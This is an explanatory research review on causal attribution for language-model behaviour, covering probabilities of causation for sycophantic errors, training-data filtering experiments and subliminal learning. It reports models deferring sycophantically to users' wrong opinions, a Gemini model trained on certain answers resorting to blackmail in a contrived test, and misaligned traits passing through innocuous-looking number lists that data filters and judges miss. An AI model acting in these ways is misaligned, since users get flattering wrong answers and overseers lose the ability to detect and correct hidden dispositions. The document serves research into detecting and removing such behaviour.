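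The average effect may or may not be a good concept of cause, but it is the right quantity for explaining a difference between two rates, because rates are averages. The gap between 12% and 4% is the same whether the user's opinion made errors more likely on every question or only on some. But the average is a poor guide to other prompts. Suppose a stated opinion raises the error rate by 10 points on medical questions and lowers it by 5 points on arithmetic, perhaps because the model checks the user's sum. On an equal mix of the two, opinions raise the rate by 2.5 points. If 80% of the questions are arithmetic, they lower it by 2 points. Dupré accepts that, in the same way, whether smoking causes heart attacks could depend on how many people exercise. A tester who wants to predict rates on new prompts therefore has a practical reason to look for the backgrounds that Eells cared about, even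 without agreeing with him about the meaning of "cause".

### From a general claim to a single case

Sober also uses an average, though only to measure how strong a cause is:

strength = Σᵢ [P(E | C, Bᵢ) − P(E | not C, Bᵢ)] × P(Bᵢ)

Here C is the cause, E is the effect, and P(Bᵢ) is how common background i is. In the 1,000-question experiment, the user's opinion has a causal strength of 0.12 − 0.04, or 0.08. Sober uses differences rather than ratios because a factor that raises a probability from 0.25 to 0.75 seems more powerful than one that raises it from 0.001 to 0.003, although both triple it.

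His Connecting Principle uses this strength as evidence about single cases. If C is a cause of E with strength m in some population, and both C and E occurred in a case from that population, then the claim that C caused E in that case has support m. The population should match everything the investigator knows about the case. For example, if we know Harry's age, weight and diet, we should look at how smoking affects people who share them.

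Support is a score from −1 to 1, not a probability, so 0.08 doesn't mean that the opinion caused 8% of the wrong answers. Support is most useful for comparing possible causes. Suppose a prompt contains a stated opinion and a confident tone, and the probability of a wrong answer is 12%. That probability would be 4% without the opinion and 10% without the tone. The support is then 0.08 for the opinion and 0.02 for the tone, so if the model gives a wrong answer, the opinion is the better guess for the cause.

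Sober notes that if two causes work together, asking which one was responsible may make no sense, like asking whether a match lit because it was dry or because there was oxygen. Similarly, if a confident tone has an effect only when the user states an opinion, some wrong answers will depend on both the tone and the opinion.

Papineau objects that the principle doesn't justify a conclusion about Harry, even if we know that smoking and high cholesterol both cause heart attacks and that Harry smoked and had high cholesterol. Given his other circumstances, smoking alone might have made a difference, or cholesterol alone, or both, or neither. The general facts are consistent with all four possibilities, so choosing between them takes further assumptions about the background causes. Sober was "by no means confident" that his principle was right and thought it might need more assumptions.

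### What an attributable fraction leaves out

Courts have to decide individual cases with evidence about populations. *Causation, Truth, and the Law* (2008) discusses lawsuits over the chemical TCE, in which a court typically asks whether a person's cancer would have occurred without the exposure. Epidemiologists can usually provide only rates. A common way to get from rates to a case is the attributable fraction:

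attributable fraction = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

where r₁ is the rate with the exposure and r₀ is the rate without it. For the 1,000 questions, this is (12% − 4%) / 12%, or two thirds. It is tempting to conclude that the user's opinion caused two thirds of the wrong answers.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, show why it can be a mistake to read the attributable fraction as the share of cases to which an exposure contributed. They imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, when 18 would have done so without the exposure. The attributable fraction is 6/24, or 25%. The radiation may have caused leukemia in six soldiers and done nothing to the rest. Or it may have made leukemia develop five years early in everyone who was going to get it.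 In that case it contributed to all 24 cases, although only six of them would otherwise have fallen outside the 20 years. The same data therefore fit a contribution to 25% of cases or to 100%, and a larger study wouldn't help distinguish the two.

Greenland and Robins call the six cases that wouldn't have occurred in the period without the exposure "excess" cases, and every case to which the exposure contributed an "etiologic" case. They give the example of a soldier shot dead by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. The bullet caused his death, even if the shell would have killed him anyway.

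A language model's answer can have a backup cause, although it has no date of onset. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to each of 40 questions whether or not the prompt includes the user's opinion. It misremembers a fact when the opinion is absent, but might copy the user when the opinion is present. The opinion would then have contributed to those 40 answers, even though removing it wouldn't correct any of them. Comparing outputs can't distinguish copying from misremembering, but a good analysis of the model's internal features might. This is one advantage of studying single outputs closely, but it doesn't help explain the gap between the error rates with and without the opinion, because those 40 errors count toward both.

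Attributable fractions also don't have to add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year:

| | Doesn't drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate would fall from 12 to 3 if they didn't smoke, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. It would fall from 12 to 4 if they didn't drink, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The two shares add up to 142% because cases that require both causes are counted twice.

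Shapley values would avoid the double counting by crediting smoking with 6 of the 12 cases and alcohol with 5. But as with duplicate training examples, these credits don't predict the effect of removing a cause. If these people stopped smoking, the rate would fall by 9, not 6. So it can be misleading to say that some percentage of a model's sycophancy is "due to" users' opinions without specifying whether the percentage predicts the effect of removing those opinions or is a share of a fixed total.

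### What rates of 12% and 4% leave open

A user's opinion can also prevent errors. A model might check a claim more thoroughly when the user asserts it, and avoid an error it would otherwise have made. If the model runs without randomness, each of the 1,000 questions belongs to one of four groups: the model is wrong with or without the opinion, wrong only with it (the opinion caused the error), wrong only without it (the opinion prevented the error), or right either way.

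Write a for the number of errors the opinion caused, b for the number it prevented, and c for the number of questions on which the model is wrong either way. The two rates give two equations:

a + c = 120 and b + c = 40

Subtracting one from the other gives a − b = 80, but two equations can't determine three unknowns. Since c can be anything from 0 to 40, many combinations fit, including these:

| Wrong either way | Caused | Prevented | Right either way | Share of the 120 errors caused |
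|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 0 | 880 | 67% |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 860 | 83% |
| 0 | 120 | 40 | 840 | 100% |

The last column is the probability of causation, the chance that a case with both the suspected cause and the effect would not have shown the effect without the cause. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call it the probability of necessity. (Some lawyers and epidemiologists use "probability of causation" for the share of etiologic cases instead, which would also include errors that the model copied from the user but would have made anyway.) Tian and Pearl prove that it lies between two bounds:

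max(0, r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀) / r₁

For rates of 12% and 4%, the bounds are two thirds and one. The attributable fraction, two thirds, is therefore the lowest possible value, not the best estimate. The bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions.

The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that cases with and without the cause would have had the same rates under the same conditions. The tester ensures this by asking the same questions with and without the cause. Records of real conversations may not meet this condition, because users might state mistaken opinions mostly on hard questions.

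Courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the point at which an exposure is more likely than not to have caused a person's illness. Tian and Pearl confirm that if r₁ is more than twice r₀, the probability of causation must be above one half, provided there is no confounding. The reverse doesn't hold, because rates of 5% and 4% are compatible with any probability of causation from 20% to 100%. If both rates were 4%, the opinion might do nothing, or it might cause all 40 errors that occur with it and prevent 40 different errors that occur without it. A cause could therefore be responsible for every bad answer that a tester examines and have no effect on the rate.

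### Combining an experiment with people's own choices

Sometimes a second source of data narrows the range. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a painkiller that a man took before he died. In a randomized experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it. The attributable fraction is only 12.5%, which seems to favor the manufacturer. When patients chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. This seems to favor the manufacturer even more.

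Together, however, the two sets of data show that the drug killed him, which neither could show alone. Of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, say 1,000 took the drug. According to the experiment, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken it. But 28 non-users did die, which accounts for all of those deaths. The two users who died would therefore have survived without the drug, so the probability of causation is 100%, leaving aside sampling error.

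The numbers are contrived, but the method could work for language models. A developer could compare the error rate in ordinary conversations, where users choose whether to state an opinion, with the rate in an experiment that adds opinions to similar conversations or removes them. The developer might learn much more about the errors that follow users' own remarks from both sets of data than from the experiment alone.

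### Studying only the bad answers

The additive view is right to the extent that individual outcomes determine the difference in rates. A tester who knows both outcomes for every question can calculate that difference exactly, by subtracting the number of errors prevented from the number caused and dividing by 1,000. But the tester can't work out either number from the two rates alone.

However, the calculation requires the answers with and without the opinion for all 1,000 questions, and researchers often start with the bad answers. Suppose the opinion caused 100 errors and prevented 20, as in the middle row of the table. A tester collects the 120 wrong answers and runs those questions again without the opinion. The model corrects 100 of them, so the tester predicts that removing opinions from all the prompts would reduce errors from 120 to 20. Errors would fall only to 40, because the 20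 that the opinion had prevented would appear. In the last row, the same method predicts no errors, but there would again be 40.

The method can even get the direction of an effect wrong. If a stated opinion causes 30 errors and prevents 50, it lowers the number of errors by 20. Someone who studied only the wrong answers would find 30 cases of harm and no cases of benefit, because the model answered correctly wherever the opinion helped. They would wrongly conclude that the opinion increases errors, and collecting more wrong answers would only make that conclusion seem better supported.

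Chen, Ying and colleagues' study of sycophantic agreement likewise covered only errors that the user's remark had caused, so it can't show how much such remarks raise the overall error rate. To measure that, a tester also has to check correct answers, possibly many of them. In the middle row, the 20 prevented errors are among 880 correct answers. A random sample of 200 correct answers would contain only four or five of those errors, so the estimate would be rough.

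### Assumptions that close the gap

The simplest assumption is that the opinion never prevents an error, which epidemiologists call "no prevention". Then b is zero, the opinion caused 80 errors, and the probability of causation is exactly two thirds. A single prevented error disproves the assumption. Tian and Pearl offer a partial check for when testers can't observe both outcomes. If a cause never prevents its effect, the rate of the effect when people choose whether to have the cause must lie between the rate when everyone has it and the rate when nobody does. Passing the check doesn't prove the assumption, since prevention could be too weak to push the rate outside that range.

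The no-prevention assumption, that an exposure never prevents the outcome, is plausible for some exposures, such as a poison, but less so for words in a prompt, which a model can use in many ways. An alternative is to assume a form of statistical independence. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimators under each assumption and warns that both may fail in practice.

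Researchers can also narrow the range by sorting cases into similar groups, as Kuroki (2012) does in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 questions are especially hard, and the tester knows the error rates for the hard questions and the others separately:

| Questions | Number | Wrong with opinion | Wrong without | Caused | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
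| Hard | 50 | 30 | 38 | 0 to 12 | 8 to 20 |
| Other | 950 | 90 | 2 | 88 to 90 | 0 to 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 40 | 88 to 102 | 8 to 22 |

The number of errors on hard questions fell by eight, so the opinion must have prevented at least eight. It can't have caused more than 12 errors on hard questions, because the model got only 12 of them right without it. Across all questions, the opinion caused between 88 and 102 of the 120 errors, so the probability of causation is between 73% and 85%. The overall rates are still 12% and 4%, but the tester now knows that the opinion prevented some errors and didn't cause all of the errors that occurred.

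This works only if the groups differ in how they respond to the opinion. Sorting the questions by length, for example, might not tighten the bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) extends the approach to cases where researchers know only part of the causal structure, such as one step by which the cause produces its effect. Its method gives tighter bounds, but even a randomized experiment doesn't generally determine a single value.

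Applying any of these figures to a particular answer requires one more assumption. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* explains that the share of cases an exposure caused equals the probability that it caused a particular individual's case only if that individual is a random draw from the population. A wrong answer that a user posts online because it is absurdly deferential is not a random draw from the 120. The opinion may be much more likely to have caused that answer than to have caused a typical one, but the two rates aren't enough to calculate how much more likely.

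The general claim also depends on the population. Greenland and Robins use the example of phenylketonuria, a genetic condition that can cause severe intellectual disability, but only in people whose diet contains enough phenylalanine. If everyone ate very little of it, the fraction of disability attributable to the gene would approach zero, even though the gene would be just as common. Similarly, the two thirds in the 1,000-question experiment depends on the questions as well as the model. If the tester used questions on which the model was almost never unsure, the same model might ignore nearly every stated opinion, and the fraction could be close to zero.

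## Does changing the training examples blamed for a tendency change its rate?

A tester can remove an opinion from a prompt in seconds and see whether the rate of a tendency changes. Testing a cause in the training data requires removing or altering the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model. If those examples cause the tendency, changing them should shift its rate more than changing randomly chosen examples in the same way.

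Kowal and colleagues got this result for emergent misalignment, but they had deliberately made half the examples in their datasets faulty. Ordinary assistant training data has no deliberately added cause for the methods to find.

### Seven habits of an assistant

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried the test on ordinary data. They used OLMo 3 7B as it was after mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that focuses on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the published model's fine-tuning data. To save money, they trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters.

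They then picked seven behaviors that the fine-tuned model showed more than the mid-trained one: using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. For each behavior, they wrote 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

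Four methods scored every training example for every behavior:

- Influence functions, with the same approximation of the Hessian that Grosse and colleagues used.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations from made-up answers with and without the behavior.
- An activation method, which checks whether fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on a document in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the behavior.
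- A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, which read each document and rated how much it might encourage the behavior.

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples, and in a second round the top 25%, then retrained and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Refusal fell, but for the other six behaviors, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal. One apparent success, the probe's result for ethical frameworks, came from a retraining run that had gone badly. The resulting model behaved like the mid-trained one in every other respect too.

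The phrase "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising case. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The researchers removed 50 times that many documents, but the model validated feelings as often as before. In an even more direct attempt to change a tendency, they removed the double asterisks that produce bold type from training documents that used it, but the retrained model used bold in just as many of its answers.

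These failures could mean that the scoring methods don't work at all, so Rosser and Lee also tried them on a case with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method chose 6,000 of the 12,000 to remove:

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
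| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work when there is a distinct bad source to find. But two results in the table are hard to explain by adding up the effects of single examples. Random removal took out half the risky examples and half the harmless ones, but lowered the rate by only a quarter. Influence functions found slightly more of the risky examples than the activation method did, yet left about twice as much misalignment.

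### Did fine-tuning teach the habits or bring them out?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning might teach the behaviors through faint cues spread over nearly all the data. Or the mid-trained model might already have had the behaviors, as parts of one or more assistant characters that almost any fine-tuning might bring out. They lean toward the second explanation for OLMo 3, partly because its mid-training data included Tülu 3, an earlier set of assistant training data.

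Their best evidence comes from training on coding problems alone. The resulting model leaned liberal and presented both sides, although coding problems rarely call for either. Bold text and validating feelings were less prominent, and refusal did not increase. When the researchers added the documents they had blamed for refusal, based on the judge and the probe, refusal came back.

They also tried starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," a common opening in its reasoning traces. This moved most of the behaviors toward their fine-tuned levels without any fine-tuning, but refusal again didn't change. Part of the original gap was probably a side effect of the measurement, because the mid-trained model often lost track of the question. It gave a usable assistant-style answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after fine-tuning, and without such an answer it couldn't show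 behaviors like presenting both sides of a question.

Validating feelings fits this account less well. Another test suggested that the model had learned this behavior from fine-tuning, but filtering didn't remove it. Removing 10% of the data worked better for this behavior when Rosser and Lee started from a version of OLMo 3 that had not been through mid-training, as one would expect if the behavior came partly from mid-training.

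This is a practical problem for the additive view. Suppose any 5,000 of the 25,000 assistant answers are enough to bring out the character. Removing any single answer, or any 2,500, would then change nothing, although removing all of them would eliminate the behavior. Duplicate examples cause the same problem on a much smaller scale.

Rose's view fits better. On the second explanation, the cause is a feature all the documents share, that an assistant is answering a user. This feature can't distinguish one document from another, just as smoking can't distinguish one person from another in a population where everyone smokes. The researchers found signs of it only by training different models and comparing them. The idea of an assistant character also fits the view that one internal state explains both outputs and rates, but Rosser and Lee didn't locate such a state.

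The study used only 100 questions per behavior, so it could have missed modest effects. It also trained an adapter on just 1% of the data, and full fine-tuning on all of it might change the model more.

### Dropping an answer or replacing it

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into the same problem with Gemini. Filtering the data used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often worked poorly. That data had seemed a good place to intervene because, in the team's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, models that had been through only pretraining and SFT scored very similarly to production models on tests of safety-relevant behavior.

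The follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, replaces answers as well as dropping them. The team took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to them. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model showed two odd behaviors: date confusion, in which it doubts that it is really 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Neither appeared when the team used the answers already in OLMo's data, which two other models had written.

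The team then looked for small groups of prompts that made the difference. For date confusion, it tried the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. For blackmail, it tried the 540 for which either set involved role-play. The results had the same pattern in both cases:

| Answers to the small group | Answers to all other prompts | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Present |
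| OLMo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Present |

The last two rows differ because they involve different comparisons. Dropping the prompts compares Gemini's answers with no answers, and the model then apparently learns the behavior from the rest of Gemini's data. Replacing the answers compares them with other answers to the same prompts, which show the model a different way to respond. As in the example of the stolen bike, a good explanation depends on which alternative is being considered.

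In the first row, Gemini's answers to the small group were enough to produce the behavior, even with OLMo's answers everywhere else. They were therefore a real cause, although other answers could have produced the behavior without them. This meets much of the objection that replacement doesn't just remove a cause, because the new answers might actively prevent the behavior.

Google DeepMind points out that methods that estimate the effect of removing a few examples suit behaviors that need those examples, but not behaviors that any large enough part of the data would produce. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) similarly warns that when a model generates training data for other models, one of its dispositions can survive the removal of harmful actions from that data.

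The team tested groups of prompts that it had guessed might matter, and it calls the results preliminary. Only the date prompts had an unusually large effect on date confusion, whereas almost every group affected blackmail. Blackmail increased when Gemini's answers were used for 89 prompts (less than 1% of the data) that either model had refused. A third trait, expressing negative emotion when a user keeps rejecting the model's answers, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on which model had answered them. A single internal "Gemini-ness" is therefore unlikely to explain all three behaviors.

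In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether the fault lies in which examples are chosen or in how they are changed. They studied abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. For each of four models with one to seven billion parameters, they used influence functions to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5% that should most discourage it. Then they deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the answers.

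Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights revealed no consistent trend. Rewriting the answers in the same examples did change the abstention rate, which rose when the new answers were abstentions and fell when they weren't. Both changes were larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples. The increase was concentrated on the kinds of unanswerable question that the researchers had used to compute the scores.

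They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. These are some of its scores on three safety benchmarks, where 1 is safest:

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | HarmBench | WildGuard | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.792 |
| Delete those that most encourage refusal | 0.825 | 0.947 | 0.784 |
| Double the weight of the same examples | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.779 |
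| Rewrite them to refuse | 0.859 | 0.952 | 0.880 |
| Rewrite them to comply | 0.416 | 0.514 | 0.334 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.346 |

On the first two benchmarks, the choice of which examples to rewrite made a large difference. On WildJailbreak, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the chosen ones. The rewriting that made the model safer also worsened its score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

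Rewriting the influential examples teaches the model something new, so it shows where a developer can change the rate but is much weaker evidence about where the original rate came from. It therefore doesn't establish that those examples caused the behavior and that deletion was too weak to show it. Luo and colleagues say that the effect of rewriting doesn't test what influence functions predict, which is the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. Their result favors the view that explaining outputs and explaining rates are separate questions, because the effect on the rate depended on what the researchers did to an example, not only on its high score.

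### Habits that developers can trace to a block of data

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that such failures arise because developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate blocks, each with its own purpose, and models learn accidental features of the blocks. The researchers looked for causes in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers have published about 940,000 fine-tuning examples.

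The method starts from one bad answer. A language model lists ten features of the answer and ten of the prompt, and a judge picks out the features that make the answer bad. The method then finds the 1,000 closest matches among the features of training answers, and counts the kinds of prompt those answers came with. In one case, Tülu 3 wrote code nobody asked for. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 came with prompts in formal, elaborate language, like the prompt that produced the bad answer. One such formal word, "elucidate", appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

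This explanation starts with a single output but ends with a correlation across thousands of examples. No single example contains the correlation, and each may be reasonable by itself. So in Murray and colleagues' method, per-example attribution is useful for suggesting what to count across examples.

They tested two such explanations by changing the data and retraining. Tülu 3 sometimes denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and it had apparently learned to reject the form of the question as well as the false claim. Either removing those examples or adding ones that accepted true claims made the error less common. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Removing the larger dataset that contained the 250,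 about 11,000 examples in all, also made the model contradict true statements less often in general, so the blocks of training data interact.

The other case was a habit of ending solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appeared in over 100,000 training examples, including 93% of those with this two-part format. When the researchers removed only the phrase from these examples, the model never used it.

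Editing the text therefore worked for this phrase but not for bold type in OLMo 3, probably because the model had learned the phrase only from those examples, whereas a mid-trained model has already seen a lot of bold text. These retraining experiments did not include the reinforcement learning that normally follows fine-tuning. In the published versions of Tülu 3, later training strengthened some accidental habits and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no simple way to predict which.

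### Predicting what preference training will change

After fine-tuning, developers often train a model on preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* introduces a method for predicting, before training, which behaviors DPO will strengthen or weaken.

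The full paper, by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explains how the forecasts work. The researchers run both answers in each pair through a sparse autoencoder and group its features into concepts, such as refusal. In a simplified case with one feature per concept, each pair i gets a score:

uᵢ = (1 if the chosen answer contains the concept, otherwise 0) − (1 if the rejected answer does, otherwise 0)

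They also sort the pairs by topic and calculate

Δ = (average u within a topic) − (average u in all other pairs)

Suppose that among pairs about weapons, 20% have a refusal only in the chosen answer and 60% have one only in the rejected answer. The average u for weapons pairs is then −0.4. If the average is zero for all other pairs, Δ is −0.4, and the forecast is that DPO will make the model refuse less often when people ask about weapons.

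They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset with about 260,000 pairs. Across concepts, the forecasts explained 90% of the variance in how much the model's answers changed. For particular kinds of prompt, they explained only 58%, perhaps because each kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The 0.9 is impressive, but it describes changes in internal features on prompts from Dolci itself, which are easier to predict than the rate of a behavior on new prompts. One forecast was correct on separate benchmarks. The data appeared to reward compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model complied with more of them.

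These forecasts are averages over pairs, so their success supports a modest version of the additive view, that simple sums over examples can predict the direction and relative size of many changes. A concept that appears in both answers of every pair scores zero, however common it is, so the forecasts don't explain the level from which a change starts. Sycophancy, for example, was already high on general tests before DPO and barely changed. The method found an increase only on speculative or nonsensical physics questions, where the trained model praised the user.

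Preventing the predicted changes was harder than predicting them. Bhalla and colleagues tried removing examples or single tokens, steering during training, and lowering the reward for answers that showed an unwanted concept. Using the last method in reverse, to raise the reward for refusal, fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests in models of up to 70 billion parameters. But of four behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt, including the praise for physics questions, even the best method produced a statistically reliable reduction in only one, the invention of web links. DPO still strengthened another of the four, writing a peculiar genre of fan fiction, after the researchers filtered out the matching examples. They later found many more such stories in data from the earlier fine-tuning stage.

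### What separates the successes from the failures

Narrow behaviors aren't always easier to remove than broad ones. Saying "Your feelings are valid" is a very narrow behavior, yet it persisted. Emergent misalignment affects answers on many subjects, but it disappeared when the judge model removed nearly all the risky financial advice.

It matters more whether the cause is concentrated in part of the data and whether anything else could replace it. Two measurements for a group of examples G help to distinguish these conditions:

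effect of removal = rate with G and the rest of the data − rate with the rest alone

effect of addition = rate with G and a neutral dataset − rate with the neutral dataset alone

If effects added up, the effect of removing G would equal the effect of adding it. In the financial advice test, both are 18.72 percentage points, but they are equal by construction because the rest of the data was harmless. For refusal in OLMo 3, both effects are positive. For date confusion in Gemini, removal has almost no effect and addition has a large one, so G is a cause, but other data can produce the behavior without it. For OLMo 3's liberal lean, removal did little, and training on coding problems alone produced the behavior, so there was probably little left for any group to add.

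A developer who measures only the effect of removal can't distinguish the last two cases. In the first, replacing the answers in G may work. In the second, the developer probably has to look at earlier training, or at what all the data have in common.

The starting model may already have the behavior, which is one kind of backup and accounts for many of the failures. Llama 3.1 presumably had no habit of hoping that its math was correct, and OLMo 3 didn't start refusing when it trained on code. General sycophancy, by contrast, was already present before DPO. But the backup can also be in the same dataset, as it was for date confusion, so testing the starting model for the behavior isn't enough.

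Moving from single examples to groups isn't enough by itself. Rosser and Lee scored examples against a whole behavior and removed thousands at a time, but still failed on six of seven behaviors. Murray and colleagues started with one bad answer and succeeded. Their groups shared a specific accidental feature, while the highest-scoring examples may have nothing in common but their scores. The quality of the scores matters too. Influence functions barely beat random removal even in the test with a known cause, and *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) found that such scores identified the responsible data for only some combinations of model and trait.

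Filtering seems to be more dependable for knowledge than for tendencies. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* removed material about biological threats from pretraining data. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of papers on the subject, the filtered models did noticeably worse on a test of hazardous knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data. A model can hardly work out the details of a pathogen from unrelated text, but it can apparently learn how an assistant behaves from almost any conversation with one.

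## Can training data carry a tendency that no single example shows?

A judge model could find nearly all the risky financial advice in Rosser and Lee's dataset because the risk is visible in individual examples. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait, so a judge that reads the examples one at a time can't detect it.

### Owls in lists of numbers

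Cloud, Le and colleagues first demonstrated in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that training data can carry a tendency that no single example shows. They told a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it write lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". After filtering out any reference to owls, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student then named owls as its favorite animal much more often than before. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and it appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning about math problems instead of numbers. Training on a misaligned teacher's numbers likewise made the student misaligned, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

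The size of the effect varies a lot. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, trained students on 30,000 lists for each animal, and their Llama 3.1 8B students named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, trained the same model on 10,000 lists with a different recipe, and the model's preferences hardly changed. They got a clear effect after adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's standing instructions.

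Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the trait in the data. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify them, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the pattern. None of this worked reliably. The trait also failed to pass between different models. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5. If the lists contained an ordinary hint about owls, any capable student should have been able to learn from it. (Hu and colleagues cite more recent work in which traits do pass between different models, when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.)

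### Three ways for an example not to show a cause

"No single example shows the trait" could mean any of the following:

- A human reader can't see the trait in the example.
- A method that receives only that example can't detect the trait, though it might with more data or other models to compare.
- The example has no bearing on the trait by itself, even in principle, although the examples together do.

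A small puzzle illustrates the last possibility. One document contains a random digit, say 7. Another contains 1, the last digit of the sum of 7 and a secret digit. Together they show that the secret is 4, since 7 + 4 = 11. But each document alone would be equally likely whatever the secret was, so someone who had only one of them couldn't work out the secret, even with unlimited computing power.

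If training data worked like this, no explanation of single examples could account for the trait. Human readers clearly can't see the trait in the owl lists, but whether it could be found there in principle depends on how the student learns from them.

### Does each list push the student toward the teacher?

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that suggests they don't. A simplified version starts with a model with parameters θ₀. A small training step toward loving owls turns it into the teacher, with parameters θ₀ + εa, where a is the direction of the step. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about εJa, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter.

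The student starts at θ₀ and takes one small step to match the teacher's outputs on that prompt. If training minimizes the squared difference, the student's parameters change by

Δ = ηε JᵀJa

where η sets the size of the step. The student's movement in the direction of loving owls is therefore

a · Δ = ηε |Ja|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so training on any prompt, even one about numbers, moves the student toward the teacher or leaves it where it was. The argument requires the teacher and student to have the same J, and so the same starting point. If the student has a different J, the product is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

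The theorem allows for zero movement, and one of the researchers conceded in the online discussion that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone. The theorem also assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In the experiments with language models, the student was trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote.

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared learning from the teacher's full probabilities with learning from only the numbers it sampled. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a known vector to its activations, and let the student learn only a vector of its own, so that they could compare the two vectors directly. The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred lists when it had the full probabilities, but did much worse with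 only the sampled numbers, even with tens of thousands of lists. Drawing more answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts. In this setup, a few hundred prompts already contained enough information about the trait, and the student needed a lot of data mainly to average out the randomness of sampling.

Their approximation also shows how little one sampled token reveals about the trait. Averaged over N tokens, the first push toward the trait has mean s and standard deviation √(s/N), where s depends on how much the trait changes the teacher's probabilities. Suppose s is 0.0001 and the noise follows a bell curve. A single token then pushes the student toward the trait only 50.4% of the time, but the average push over 90,000 tokens is toward the trait about 99.9% of the time.

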